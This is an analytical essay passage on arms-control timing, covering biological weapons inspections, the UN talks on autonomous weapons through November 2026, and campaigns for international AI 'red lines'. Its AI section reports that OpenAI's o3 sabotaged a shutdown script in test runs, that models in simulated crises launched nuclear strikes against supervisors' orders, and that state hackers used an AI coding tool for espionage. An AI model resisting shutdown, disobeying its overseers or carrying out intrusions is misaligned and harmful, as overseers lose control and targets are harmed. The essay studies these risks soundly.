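In 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text. Countries would declare their most relevant plants and laboratories. Inspectors would visit some of them at random, and could make further visits to clear up doubts about a declaration and investigate suspected violations. The United States rejected the text that July, saying that the protocol would not achieve its aims and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

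PhRMA pressed for fewer inspections but could not settle the government's argument over them by itself. The departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce also wanted fewer inspections, while the National Security Council staff wanted stronger ones. In September 1997 PhRMA's representatives met the council's staff and insisted that the government work out a position to protect PhRMA's members. The deadlock lasted another four months, until a confrontation with Iraq over its suspected biological weapons pushed senior officials into a compromise.

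The government also had its own secrets to protect, including the Pentagon's defensive work on anthrax. When Britain proposed that countries describe every building near a declared laboratory, American officials objected because their defence laboratories stood beside other sensitive sites. Tucker reports that Pentagon officials thought nobody could verify the biological ban, even after the 1998 compromise.

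An American trial gave some support to these doubts. A US presentation published by UNODA (2021) describes a visit to a government-owned plant under "managed access", which meant that staff had to let the visitors in but could protect confidential business information. The visitors learned only a little about the plant's secrets, but they grew more suspicious of the areas they could not enter, even when staff offered other evidence. The presentation called it "almost impossible" to prove that a plant was not making weapons.

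Britain also had a large drug industry, but its government favoured random visits, as did most European governments, so a large drug industry doesn't by itself make a government reject them. The American industry's objections had changed little since the late 1990s, when the Clinton administration was still negotiating, whereas a new president had taken office in January 2001. Industry pressure probably made the protocol easier to reject, but the American government's own doubts and secrets seem to have mattered more.

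Some in the industry were willing to help afterwards. In a report for CSIS (2004), a Washington research institute, more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from drug and biotechnology companies drew up detailed plans for trial inspections. They presented the chemical industry's earlier work as the model.

### Where the talks stand in late 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. In 2022 its members set up a working group to recommend ways to strengthen it, including on verification. The group failed to finish its report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie writes that delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, after their August session. Agreement is further off than this figure suggests, because any government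 can withdraw its consent until the group adopts the whole report, and delegates have left some of the hardest subjects until last. The group's final session is due on 7–11 December.

Even if the delegates succeed, they will not have created an inspection system. They broadly agree that next year's review conference should set up another group to discuss compliance and verification, as CBW Events (2026) reported in February. But they disagree about whether any new measures should be "legally binding", and the United States questioned the use of that phrase in August.

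The main disputes that Guthrie describes are between governments, over issues such as export controls, economic sanctions and who should pay for technical assistance. Iran and Russia have both raised objections in recent sessions, and the group decides by consensus. The talks might therefore fail even if drug companies dropped all their objections to inspections.

### When an invested industry supports a ban

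An industry is most likely to support a ban if the prohibited product is a small part of its business, the rules bind its competitors, and its own experts help write them. American chemical companies met all three conditions. They sold no chemical weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention held foreign companies to similar standards, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association had spent years working on the inspection rules.

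The drug companies' case suggests that these conditions may not be enough. They sold no biological weapons either, and the protocol would have covered competitors in every country that joined. But the inspections would have come closer to their most valuable secrets and been less likely to clear an innocent company. The US government was also divided over whether it wanted inspections, whereas President Reagan proposed the chemical treaty and President Bush signed it. Two industries are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

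The two cases show that an industry's size does not reliably predict how hard it will resist. The chemical industry was enormous by 1993, but hardly any of its income depended on the weapons that the treaty banned. Timing may have mattered more for biological inspections. Negotiators in 1972 would have faced fewer commercial objections because the first genetic engineering companies did not yet exist, although the Soviet Union already wanted each state to police itself.

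By contrast, companies that make the weapon itself can lose their market to a ban. A ban on military airships in 1907 would have taken away the Lebaudy works' only customer, even if its engineers had helped to draft the text.

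## A current campaign: autonomous weapons

Governments began discussing limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, before anyone had publicly reported an attack by an autonomous drone. The campaign for a ban therefore began early, but it is still going on as armies start to buy and use the weapons. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and logistics in contested areas, according to DefenseScoop (2026). If Congress agrees, companies that make autonomous weapons will have a large market to defend.

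### Defining the weapons by what they can do

The CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) provisionally defines them in its *Rolling text* (2025) as combinations of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The person who switches on such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A News points out that a drone whose remote pilot chooses the targets doesn't qualify, and that an autonomous weapon doesn't have to use AI.

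In September 2026 the group's chair said that the definition depends on what a system can do, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function but did not adopt them. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers was based on purpose, which let armies keep lasers that could blind people but had another purpose. A definition based on capability is harder to evade, but it covers many more of the weapons that armed forces want.

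The chair also distinguished between targets chosen by people and targets chosen by the weapon. If soldiers have spotted a column of tanks and send a drone to attack it, they have chosen the targets. If they send the drone to find and destroy any tank in an area, the drone chooses the targets, and the definition covers it.

Few of the main proposals would ban everything the definition covers. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Its legal director, Cordula Droege, said the ICRC was not seeking a ban on all autonomous weapons, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), citing The Guardian. A country could accept these rules and still buy autonomous weapons that attack ships or missiles.

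### From the first talks to November 2026

The CCW's members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up the formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At a session that ended in September 2018, 26 of the 88 participating countries supported a complete ban. Russia, the United States, Israel and Japan did not, according to Meduza's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов не получили поддержки в ООН* (2018). Russia said existing law was enough but was willing to accept a political declaration on the importance of human control, which France and Germany had proposed as a compromise. The declaration also failed.

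By the review conference of December 2021, 40 countries wanted new international law, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Russia, the United States, India and Israel did most to prevent negotiations. The United States suggested spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, but this suggestion won little support. The conference gave the experts only ten days in 2022 to consider "possible measures".

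In November 2023 the members told the experts to draft the elements of an instrument. The experts finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026 and recognised in their report that human judgement and control are needed to comply with the law. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others weakened the text by having references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable, reliable and explainable removed. RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений* reports that American and Russian delegates also removed a requirement for a person to check targets preselected by AI.

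The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it objected to observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, joining the debate. No other country supported its demand that observers speak only at the end, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

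The delegates reached a compromise on 21 November, WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026) reported. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument by consensus, then recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thöni, said the others settled for the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The change lets governments that oppose a treaty take part without accepting that they are negotiating one.

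### Who wants binding rules

Support for binding rules has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 in favour of a treaty during the November conference. Supporting a treaty in a speech is easier than joining one. The figures also measure slightly different things, but the increase is too large to come only from changes in how campaigners counted.

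Reports conflict on whether France and Germany, two militarily advanced countries, support a binding law. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying The Guardian, lists them as opponents, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. IBTimes UK, relaying NPR, includes them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating such a law. The two governments may have preferred a voluntary agreement but been willing to negotiate a treaty, or one of the reports may be wrong.

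In September Turkey's delegate said the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Turkey also wanted it understood that nothing in the report limited "legitimate research, development and industrial activities" or required companies to share source code or training data. Drug companies had similar worries about trade secrets during the talks on biological weapons inspections, but Turkey was protecting work on the weapons themselves as well as civilian business.

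China's position has been less clear. In 2021 it said it favoured a ban on using the weapons, which would still have let it develop and make them. It abstained in a UN General Assembly vote on the subject in October 2026, but a month later The Guardian reported that China had supported a new protocol or said it was open to one. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity", according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

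### Budgets, battlefields and doctrine

The Pentagon first gave autonomy its own section in its budget request for 2026, asking for $13.4 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. Its 2027 request for autonomy was four times as large. Much of the news coverage reported a larger increase, based on the budget of a new office called the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

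| American budget | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon request for autonomy | $13.4 billion | $53.6 billion, including drones and logistics |
| Autonomous Warfare Group | $225.9 million received | Nearly $54 billion requested |
| Group's share of the House committee's bill | – | $1 billion |

The group's budget appears to grow more than 200-fold partly because the 2027 figure includes work that other parts of the Pentagon used to pay for. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the figure covers all unmanned systems, including purchases, maintenance and training. Many of these systems are remotely controlled, so neither 2027 figure measures planned U.S. spending on weapons that select their own targets. Even the fourfold increase may partly reflect how officials classified the spending.

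Congress may not provide the money. The administration wanted $350 billion of its defence budget to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. The House Appropriations Committee called this approach "risky and uncoordinated", and its own bill gave the group only $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate committee, by contrast, recommended about $92 billion more than the regular defence request and named drones among the areas to benefit, according to its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

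A smaller budget might not make the armed forces less dependent on autonomy. Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds* reports that the Pentagon might put cheap autonomous weapons ahead of more elaborate equipment if the reconciliation funds don't arrive. The weapons could then replace older equipment sooner, so the armed forces would have to give up more under a ban.

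Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the group had absorbed the Biden administration's Replicator programme, which aimed to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for use in the Pacific. Two administrations from different parties have therefore wanted drones in large numbers, so a change of president may not end the programme.

It is hard to tell how much armies already use autonomous weapons. In March 2021 a UN panel reported that the first attack by an autonomous drone might have happened in Libya, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, AI takes control of some drones during their final approach to a target. This helps if the enemy jams the radio link, but a person may already have chosen the target. Ukrainian manufacturers expect that reconnaissance drones will fly without operators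 but people will still decide whether to strike, according to RBC-Ukraine.

In August 2026, ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* described autonomous weapons as "already a reality". Yet experts cited by IBTimes UK said there was still no evidence that anyone had used fully autonomous lethal weapons. Some of the disagreement comes from the definition. A drone that selects a target after a person launches it meets the expert group's definition, while others reserve "fully autonomous" for a machine that needs no human direction. Outsiders also find it hard to establish whether a person approved a particular strike.

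Other military uses of AI fall outside the definition. Israel has used AI to help compile lists of targets in Gaza, but people could still decide whether to attack them. Many of the drones that kill civilians in Sudan are at most partly autonomous. These cases show that armies are quickly adopting related technology, but not that autonomous weapons are in wide use.

American doctrine is changing as well. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, sets the rules for developing and using autonomous weapons. In May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst asked whether it could keep pace with the new spending. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, replied that it "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war in Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He mentioned autonomous systems to find mines in the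 Strait of Hormuz and interceptors in space that would have to act within 90 seconds of a missile's launch.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also announced a new command for autonomous warfare, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. If Halperin's theory is right, this command would have more reason to resist a ban than any existing service, much as the Chemical Warfare Service had in 1925.

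### Did opposition grow with investment?

Campaigners said that Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia led the opposition at the 2018 session, according to Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones formales sobre los "robots asesinos"*. The Pentagon's large funding request for autonomy came eight years later, so investment on that scale can't have created the opposition, though smaller research programmes may have contributed to it.

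The American argument has changed little since then. In 2020 the United States told the expert group that the technology could have humanitarian benefits and help armies comply with the laws of war. In 2021 an American official said a voluntary code of conduct was the best way forward. Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* (2023) reported that American officials had called a ban premature that year. Calling a ban premature after nine years of talks is an example of the Collingridge dilemma. American officials proposed voluntary guidelines again in 2026.

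UN votes are some evidence that opposition has hardened. The 2024 figures in this table come from Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), and the 2025 figures from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| General Assembly's First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
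| General Assembly's First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the 2024 resolution. In 2026 the United States and Israel joined them. But the 2024 resolution arranged a meeting in New York, while the 2026 one called for negotiations, so a government could have opposed only the second without changing its mind. The United States had also changed presidents in January 2025. The votes are consistent with a harder American position, but they can't show that military spending caused it.

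The history also fits poorly with Renic's idea of a "viability window" before a weapon's first use. If the possible attack in Libya marked the end of the window, support for a ban should have peaked by about 2021, but it has more than doubled since then. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules both before and after the window would have closed. Use in war may have helped the campaign by convincing countries without the weapons that the danger was real, as the display of a Chinese laser did in 1995.

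The September 2026 changes to the experts' draft are better evidence that investment matters. They removed references to design and development, which protects the stage at which governments and companies are now spending most heavily. The evidence is still limited, because the 1995 laser protocol also did not ban development, even though armies had invested much less in blinding lasers.

### What voters will accept

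Campaigners often cite public opposition to autonomous weapons, but that opposition depends on the circumstances. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) noted that earlier surveys had asked Americans about the weapons without giving any context. His two survey experiments, also with Americans, varied the reasons for having the weapons. Support for developing them rose when other countries or armed groups might develop them too. People also became much more willing to use the weapons if this would protect American troops.

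In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found that Americans generally preferred to keep a person in control, but that this preference weakened when an autonomous weapon was less likely to hit the wrong target. This is a problem for Rosert and Sauer's advice that campaigners should rely on human dignity, because the people surveyed cared partly about accuracy, which engineers may be able to improve.

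These experiments offer some support for acting early. Once a rival has autonomous weapons and a country's own soldiers depend on them, its citizens are likely to be more willing to accept them. Campaigners would then find it harder to win public support, just as the armed forces had more to lose from a ban. But respondents were judging imagined situations, and soldiers in a real war might distrust a weapon that had failed them. The results also come from one country with unusually large armed forces, and opinion in Brazil or Austria may depend on different things.

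### Consensus and rivalry

The CCW's consensus rule could explain the deadlock even if timing played no part. If each of the 128 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a treaty, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time. Governments influence one another, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a widely supported proposal can fail whether it comes early or late.

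Procedural problems can arise even before governments discuss the substance. The members' meeting that set the dates for the 2026 talks lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will. Russia's objections prevented the November conference from carrying out its planned review of how members were applying the convention's existing rules.

However, members adopted the laser ban under the same consensus rule in 1995, after the United States dropped its opposition. The rule lets any opponent stop a treaty, but it isn't the reason a government would want to.

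Supporters could test how much the CCW's consensus rule matters by negotiating elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans did. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch thinks governments could agree on a treaty within 15 months. If the willing countries adopted one in the General Assembly, that would show that the CCW had been the main obstacle to adopting a treaty, though not to getting other countries to join. Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International, called for a separate process in December 2021 and warned that the opportunity was shrinking. Supporters have instead stayed in the CCW for another five years and won few concessions from the main holders.

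Rivalry better explains why those countries object. At the May 2026 hearing, Michael estimated that the United States led China in AI by six to twelve months and said he hoped to extend that lead. In Canfil's model, such a short lead could make an early ban attractive. American officials have tried to lengthen the lead instead, perhaps because they don't expect China to comply with an agreement. Russia is fighting a war in which drones are central, and campaigners think it obstructed the conference to avoid criticism of its own weapons.

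Rivalry and investment are difficult to separate because governments invest more when they fear a rival. Ukraine relies heavily on drones and faces an immediate threat, yet The Guardian reported that it was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. If military dependence alone determined a government's position, Ukraine would have been among the strongest opponents. It may expect the rules to permit drones whose targets a person has chosen, or it may want to keep the support of European governments. Its position also carried little risk while Russia was blocking a treaty.

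So far, rivalry and expected military value explain the opposition of the United States, Russia and Israel better than timing does. Timing may matter more in the next two years. If investment makes a ban harder, the United States is likely to seek exceptions in 2027 and 2028 for the particular weapons it is buying, and some current supporters are likely to lose enthusiasm as they buy their own. If rivalry matters more, American policy is likely to depend mainly on relations with China and Russia. American officials said that President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed human control of autonomous weapons during the week of the Geneva conference. An agreement between them after the Pentagon had bought the weapons in large numbers would be strong evidence against the claim that prohibitions are easier before investment.

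## Dangerous AI capabilities: has the time before investment passed?

Autonomous weapons are among the AI uses and abilities that campaigners want governments to prohibit. In September 2025, more than 200 people signed a statement urging governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, the signatories included ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable models.

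The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines define a red line as a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Like campaigners against weapons, they argue that governments must act before "the window for meaningful intervention closes". By mid-2026 the call had more than 300 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese AI company Z.ai signed as an organisation.

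### What came of the 2026 deadline

The statement called for a working agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. In their own plan, the organisers hoped only that by then either the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing governments would start them.

Governments have met many times to discuss AI since then, with limited results. At the 2026 review conference of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, negotiators removed all mention of AI from the draft text, as Shaw and colleagues report, and the conference still failed to agree on a final document. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

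At a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron in Paris on 9 November, ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, joined France and five other countries in a declaration called the Paris Call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that they promised to develop a common way to test models for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risks and for loss of human control, and to publish any results that are not sensitive. Developers also promised to let qualified outsiders examine their models and to maintain ways to shut them down.

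The declaration sets no shared limit on risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French Center for AI Safety, which helped organise the red lines statement, thinks the declaration is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). When the summit closed, he asked only that they begin discussions, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call by then. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said "the horse has already bolted from the stables".

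With weeks left before the campaign's deadline, governments and companies have promised to test models and share information, but not to prohibit anything. Testing could prepare the way for a prohibition, because a red line is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. Weak participation is harder to fix. Guterres said that two countries and a few companies have most of the capacity to turn AI into a weapon. He presumably meant the United States and China, and neither had signed the Paris Call when it was launched.

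### Is it too early to ban an ability?

Some people object that governments can't sensibly ban abilities that AI doesn't have yet. The red lines statement warned that AI could "soon" far surpass human capabilities. Marcus wrote in *AI red lines* that he couldn't fully endorse the word "soon", but he signed anyway because he thought people had done too little about the risks.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, support arms control for military AI but suggest that it may be too early, because governments are still working out how they will use the technology. They point to confidence-building measures governments can take in the meantime, such as openness about military research. Waiting runs into the Collingridge dilemma again, because by the time governments know how they want to use AI, they may have plans that depend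 on it.

A conditional rule could partly avoid this problem. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier statement by scientists from several countries, would require developers to show convincingly that their models won't cross a red line. Some companies already have conditional policies. According to the red lines campaign, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development of a model with critical hacking abilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

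A company gives up nothing when it makes such a conditional promise, so the promise is easy to obtain early. But it takes effect only after the company has paid for the model. Suppose a model costs 10 units to train and would then earn 30. A ban before training would cost the company 20 units, and a ban afterwards 30. The promise therefore delays the decision until a ban is most expensive, when a company acting alone will be under pressure to judge its own safeguards good enough. An outside regulator would not have the same stake in the decision.

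### Five capabilities compared

AI also already has some of the capabilities on the campaign's list, so the objection that a ban is premature can apply only to the others. The campaign gives examples of possible red lines without endorsing particular wording. This table assesses five capabilities that those examples cover.

| Capability | Does it exist? | Who pays for it and uses it | What depends on it | Likely defenders |
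|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber operations | Yes | AI companies develop it; state hackers use it | Some intelligence work, to an unknown extent | Intelligence agencies and armed forces |
| Automated AI research | In part | AI companies, for their own work | The speed at which they can build new models | AI companies and governments that want to stay ahead |
| Help with biological weapons | Companies can't rule it out | No open buyer, but companies sell related scientific skills | Revenue from legitimate science; no known doctrine | Few for the misuse; companies and scientists for the tools |
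| Self-replication outside human control | Uncertain | No known buyer | Nothing directly | Few, unless a rule also restricts useful AI agents |
| AI authority over nuclear launch | No government openly claims it | Armed forces pay for AI in command systems | Plans for faster decisions, but not AI launch authority | Few for launch authority; military planners for decision aids |

#### Hacking and AI research

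In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks that people had thought highly secure. Defenders want this ability too, because they must find a flaw before they can fix it.

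Governments already use AI for hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80–90% of an espionage campaign. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) reports about thirty targets and about four successful intrusions. Goldstein also mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive operations.

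If first use marks the end of Renic's "viability window", the window for AI hacking had closed by late 2025. It is harder to tell whether intelligence agencies now depend on the technology, because they keep their budgets and methods secret.

The campaign's suggested rule would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. An agency could apparently keep such an agent without breaking the rule, as long as the agent stayed secret and under control. States might therefore accept the rule even now, as they accepted a laser ban that did not cover the lasers their armies relied on.

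AI companies have more at stake in automated AI research. Goldstein reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and that AI wrote about 80% of the company's code. Anthropic says the length of the tasks its models can reliably complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months. These are the company's own figures, and research involves choosing questions and judging results as well as writing code. But a company that gave up this help would probably build its next model more slowly than its rivals.

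Anthropic fears that models will eventually build their own successors. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions, and the company warns that these faults could compound with each generation until people lose control.

One of the campaign's examples would prohibit AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". A company could comply by approving each round of improvement, even if its staff no longer understood the changes. As with hacking, the rule seems achievable because it would still allow most of what companies are paying for.

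#### Biological weapons and self-replication

*AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that several leading companies recently added restrictions to their models because they could not rule out that the models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. The companies' uncertainty does not prove that a novice could succeed. Shaw and colleagues say that engineering a pandemic would not be easy, but they worry about pairing AI with laboratories that run experiments for remote users.

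The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits biological weapons, and no AI company needs customers who want to make them. Companies do want to sell models that are good at biology, so a rule against any model with advanced biological skills could seriously harm both their business and the work of legitimate scientists. Requiring companies to refuse a narrow set of requests would cost them little, which gives the narrow rule some of the advantages that helped the chemical industry accept a ban.

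Timing also matters because a company can publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Anyone with suitable computers can then copy the model, run it privately and try to remove its restrictions. The company can't recall those copies, so a later ban would not undo the release even if nobody opposed the ban.

A self-replicating AI system would copy itself to other computers without permission. The red lines campaign cites 2024 forecasts that this could become possible as early as late 2025, with a median of 2027. Some experiments have found related behaviour, such as resistance to being shut down. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, tried to shut down OpenAI's o3 model during a task. According to Dodge and Hochberg, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers had explicitly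 told it to allow the shutdown.

The experiment shows why a ban on self-replication differs from most weapons bans. A company could break the ban by accident, whereas an army has to decide to fire a gas shell. However, o3 is now an old model, and avoiding a shutdown in a contrived test is far short of spreading across the internet. No major company or government is known to want AI that copies itself beyond anyone's control, so a ban should be fairly easy to adopt. Keeping to it would depend on whether developers know how to prevent such copying.

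#### Nuclear launch

In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest red line that two major holders have accepted, and they accepted it early. But they probably gave up little, because neither government had said it wanted to let AI make that decision. The rival explanation, that states mostly ban weapons they don't want, therefore fits the agreement at least as well as timing does.

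Armed forces have more interest in AI that advises commanders. The Pentagon's plan for linking its command systems uses AI to absorb and analyse information so that commanders can decide faster. Fujimoto and Benz point out that one of the plan's five main tasks is to bring nuclear command, control and communications into it. A president could keep sole authority to launch while relying on AI to assess whether an attack had begun.

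Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders in simulated crises. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. In a 2025 study of twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Because these were simulations, the results don't establish how a military system would behave, but they are a reason for caution about taking models' advice as well as about giving them launch authority.

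A ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons would still come before any known investment in that capability. Limits on AI advice would come later, because the Pentagon has already begun planning for its use. Shaw and colleagues warn that restraint becomes much harder once nuclear planners have adopted the technology.

### General investment and the banned ability

Most of the money going into AI is for services such as programming, research and office work, not for any of these five capabilities. Investors expect those services to earn the money back. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure led by OpenAI and its partners, although Dodge and Hochberg say spending has lagged well behind. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has annual revenue of $165 billion, according to Goldstein.

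A company can't always separate the AI skills it sells from those a government might want to ban. Dodge and Hochberg observe that the same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein. For example, a model learns to find dangerous software flaws partly by learning to understand software.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model earns a company 100 units a year, including 40 from programming and 1 from offensive hacking. A ban on using the model for attacks would cost the company 1 unit. A ban on any model that can find unknown software flaws would cost it 41 if removing that skill would ruin the model's ability to program. If engineers could block attacks while losing only 4 units of programming income, the cost would fall to 5.

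The company may have spent almost nothing on hacking as a separate product, yet it would fight the broad ban to protect its programming business, and its customers might too. A fair measure of investment therefore has to include everything the ban would put at risk, as well as the money spent on the prohibited ability.

By that measure, the time before investment has passed for any ban broad enough to stop companies from improving AI's general skill, but not for bans on AI launch authority or deliberate self-replication. Hacking and help with biological weapons fall in between, and whether it is too late to ban them depends largely on whether engineers can separate the dangerous ability from the useful one. Research on safeguards could also make a later ban easier, a possibility that the simple claim about timing leaves out.

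Data centres create a similar problem for inspectors. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any AI training that would use more than a set amount of computing power. Training needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so it is easier to notice than a small biological laboratory. But the same computers may serve ordinary customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector checking one training run could learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power and what its weaknesses are.

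### For and against AI arms control

Shaw and colleagues, whose article makes the fullest case for early action, want AI companies, governments and weapons experts to set common standards before companies release dangerous abilities or armed forces adopt them. They don't expect a treaty that counts or bans AI systems, and they admit that AI fits poorly with such agreements because its most important effects may come through other systems it changes.

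In April 2026 more than 100 people from these groups met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers then published seven principles. One would keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under meaningful human control, and another would make AI developers help govern risks before they materialise. The organisers plan a second conference for April 2027.

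This approach suits a fast-moving technology, since companies usually learn what their models can do before governments do. But it relies on companies to act against their own interests. Herzog, Berke, Shaw and two colleagues acknowledge that the industry has "often stopped short" of restricting its own commercially valuable models. Shaw and colleagues also say that many companies and investors don't yet regard nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility. Principles may help people agree on what a later treaty should contain, but they can't by themselves make a reluctant company or army comply.

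Dodge and Hochberg think arms control for AI would be a mistake at any stage. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, that nobody could verify limits on it, and that China would cheat while American courts made American companies obey. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down. They want the United States and its allies to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China the chips, tools and expertise it needs. They say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote their section on the current state of AI, so its factual claims are only as reliable as the sources it cites.

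The Soviet biological weapons programme supports Dodge and Hochberg's warning about cheating. But some of their evidence also weakens the case for export controls, their alternative to a treaty. They describe a scheme that allegedly hid the destination of restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. If the United States can't track chips well enough to verify a treaty, it will also struggle to enforce export controls. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that export controls still slow a rival down even if some chips get through, whereas a single secret programme can defeat a treaty.

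They also cite estimates that the West could control the supply of AI chips and tools for five to ten years, and treat this as a reason to press the advantage. In Canfil's model of secrecy, a leader that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to accept limits while it can still bargain from a stronger position. Daley similarly argues that a government will refuse inspectors if it thinks a short lead in AI could bring lasting dominance, but may value early warning of what its rival is doing if it expects that rival to catch up.

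Daley defends a more modest bargain than a ban, in which each side would keep developing AI but would get some warning of the other's largest projects. He doubts that better technology alone would make this possible. If a country fears spying, it will show inspectors less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents at home can then use the doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying.

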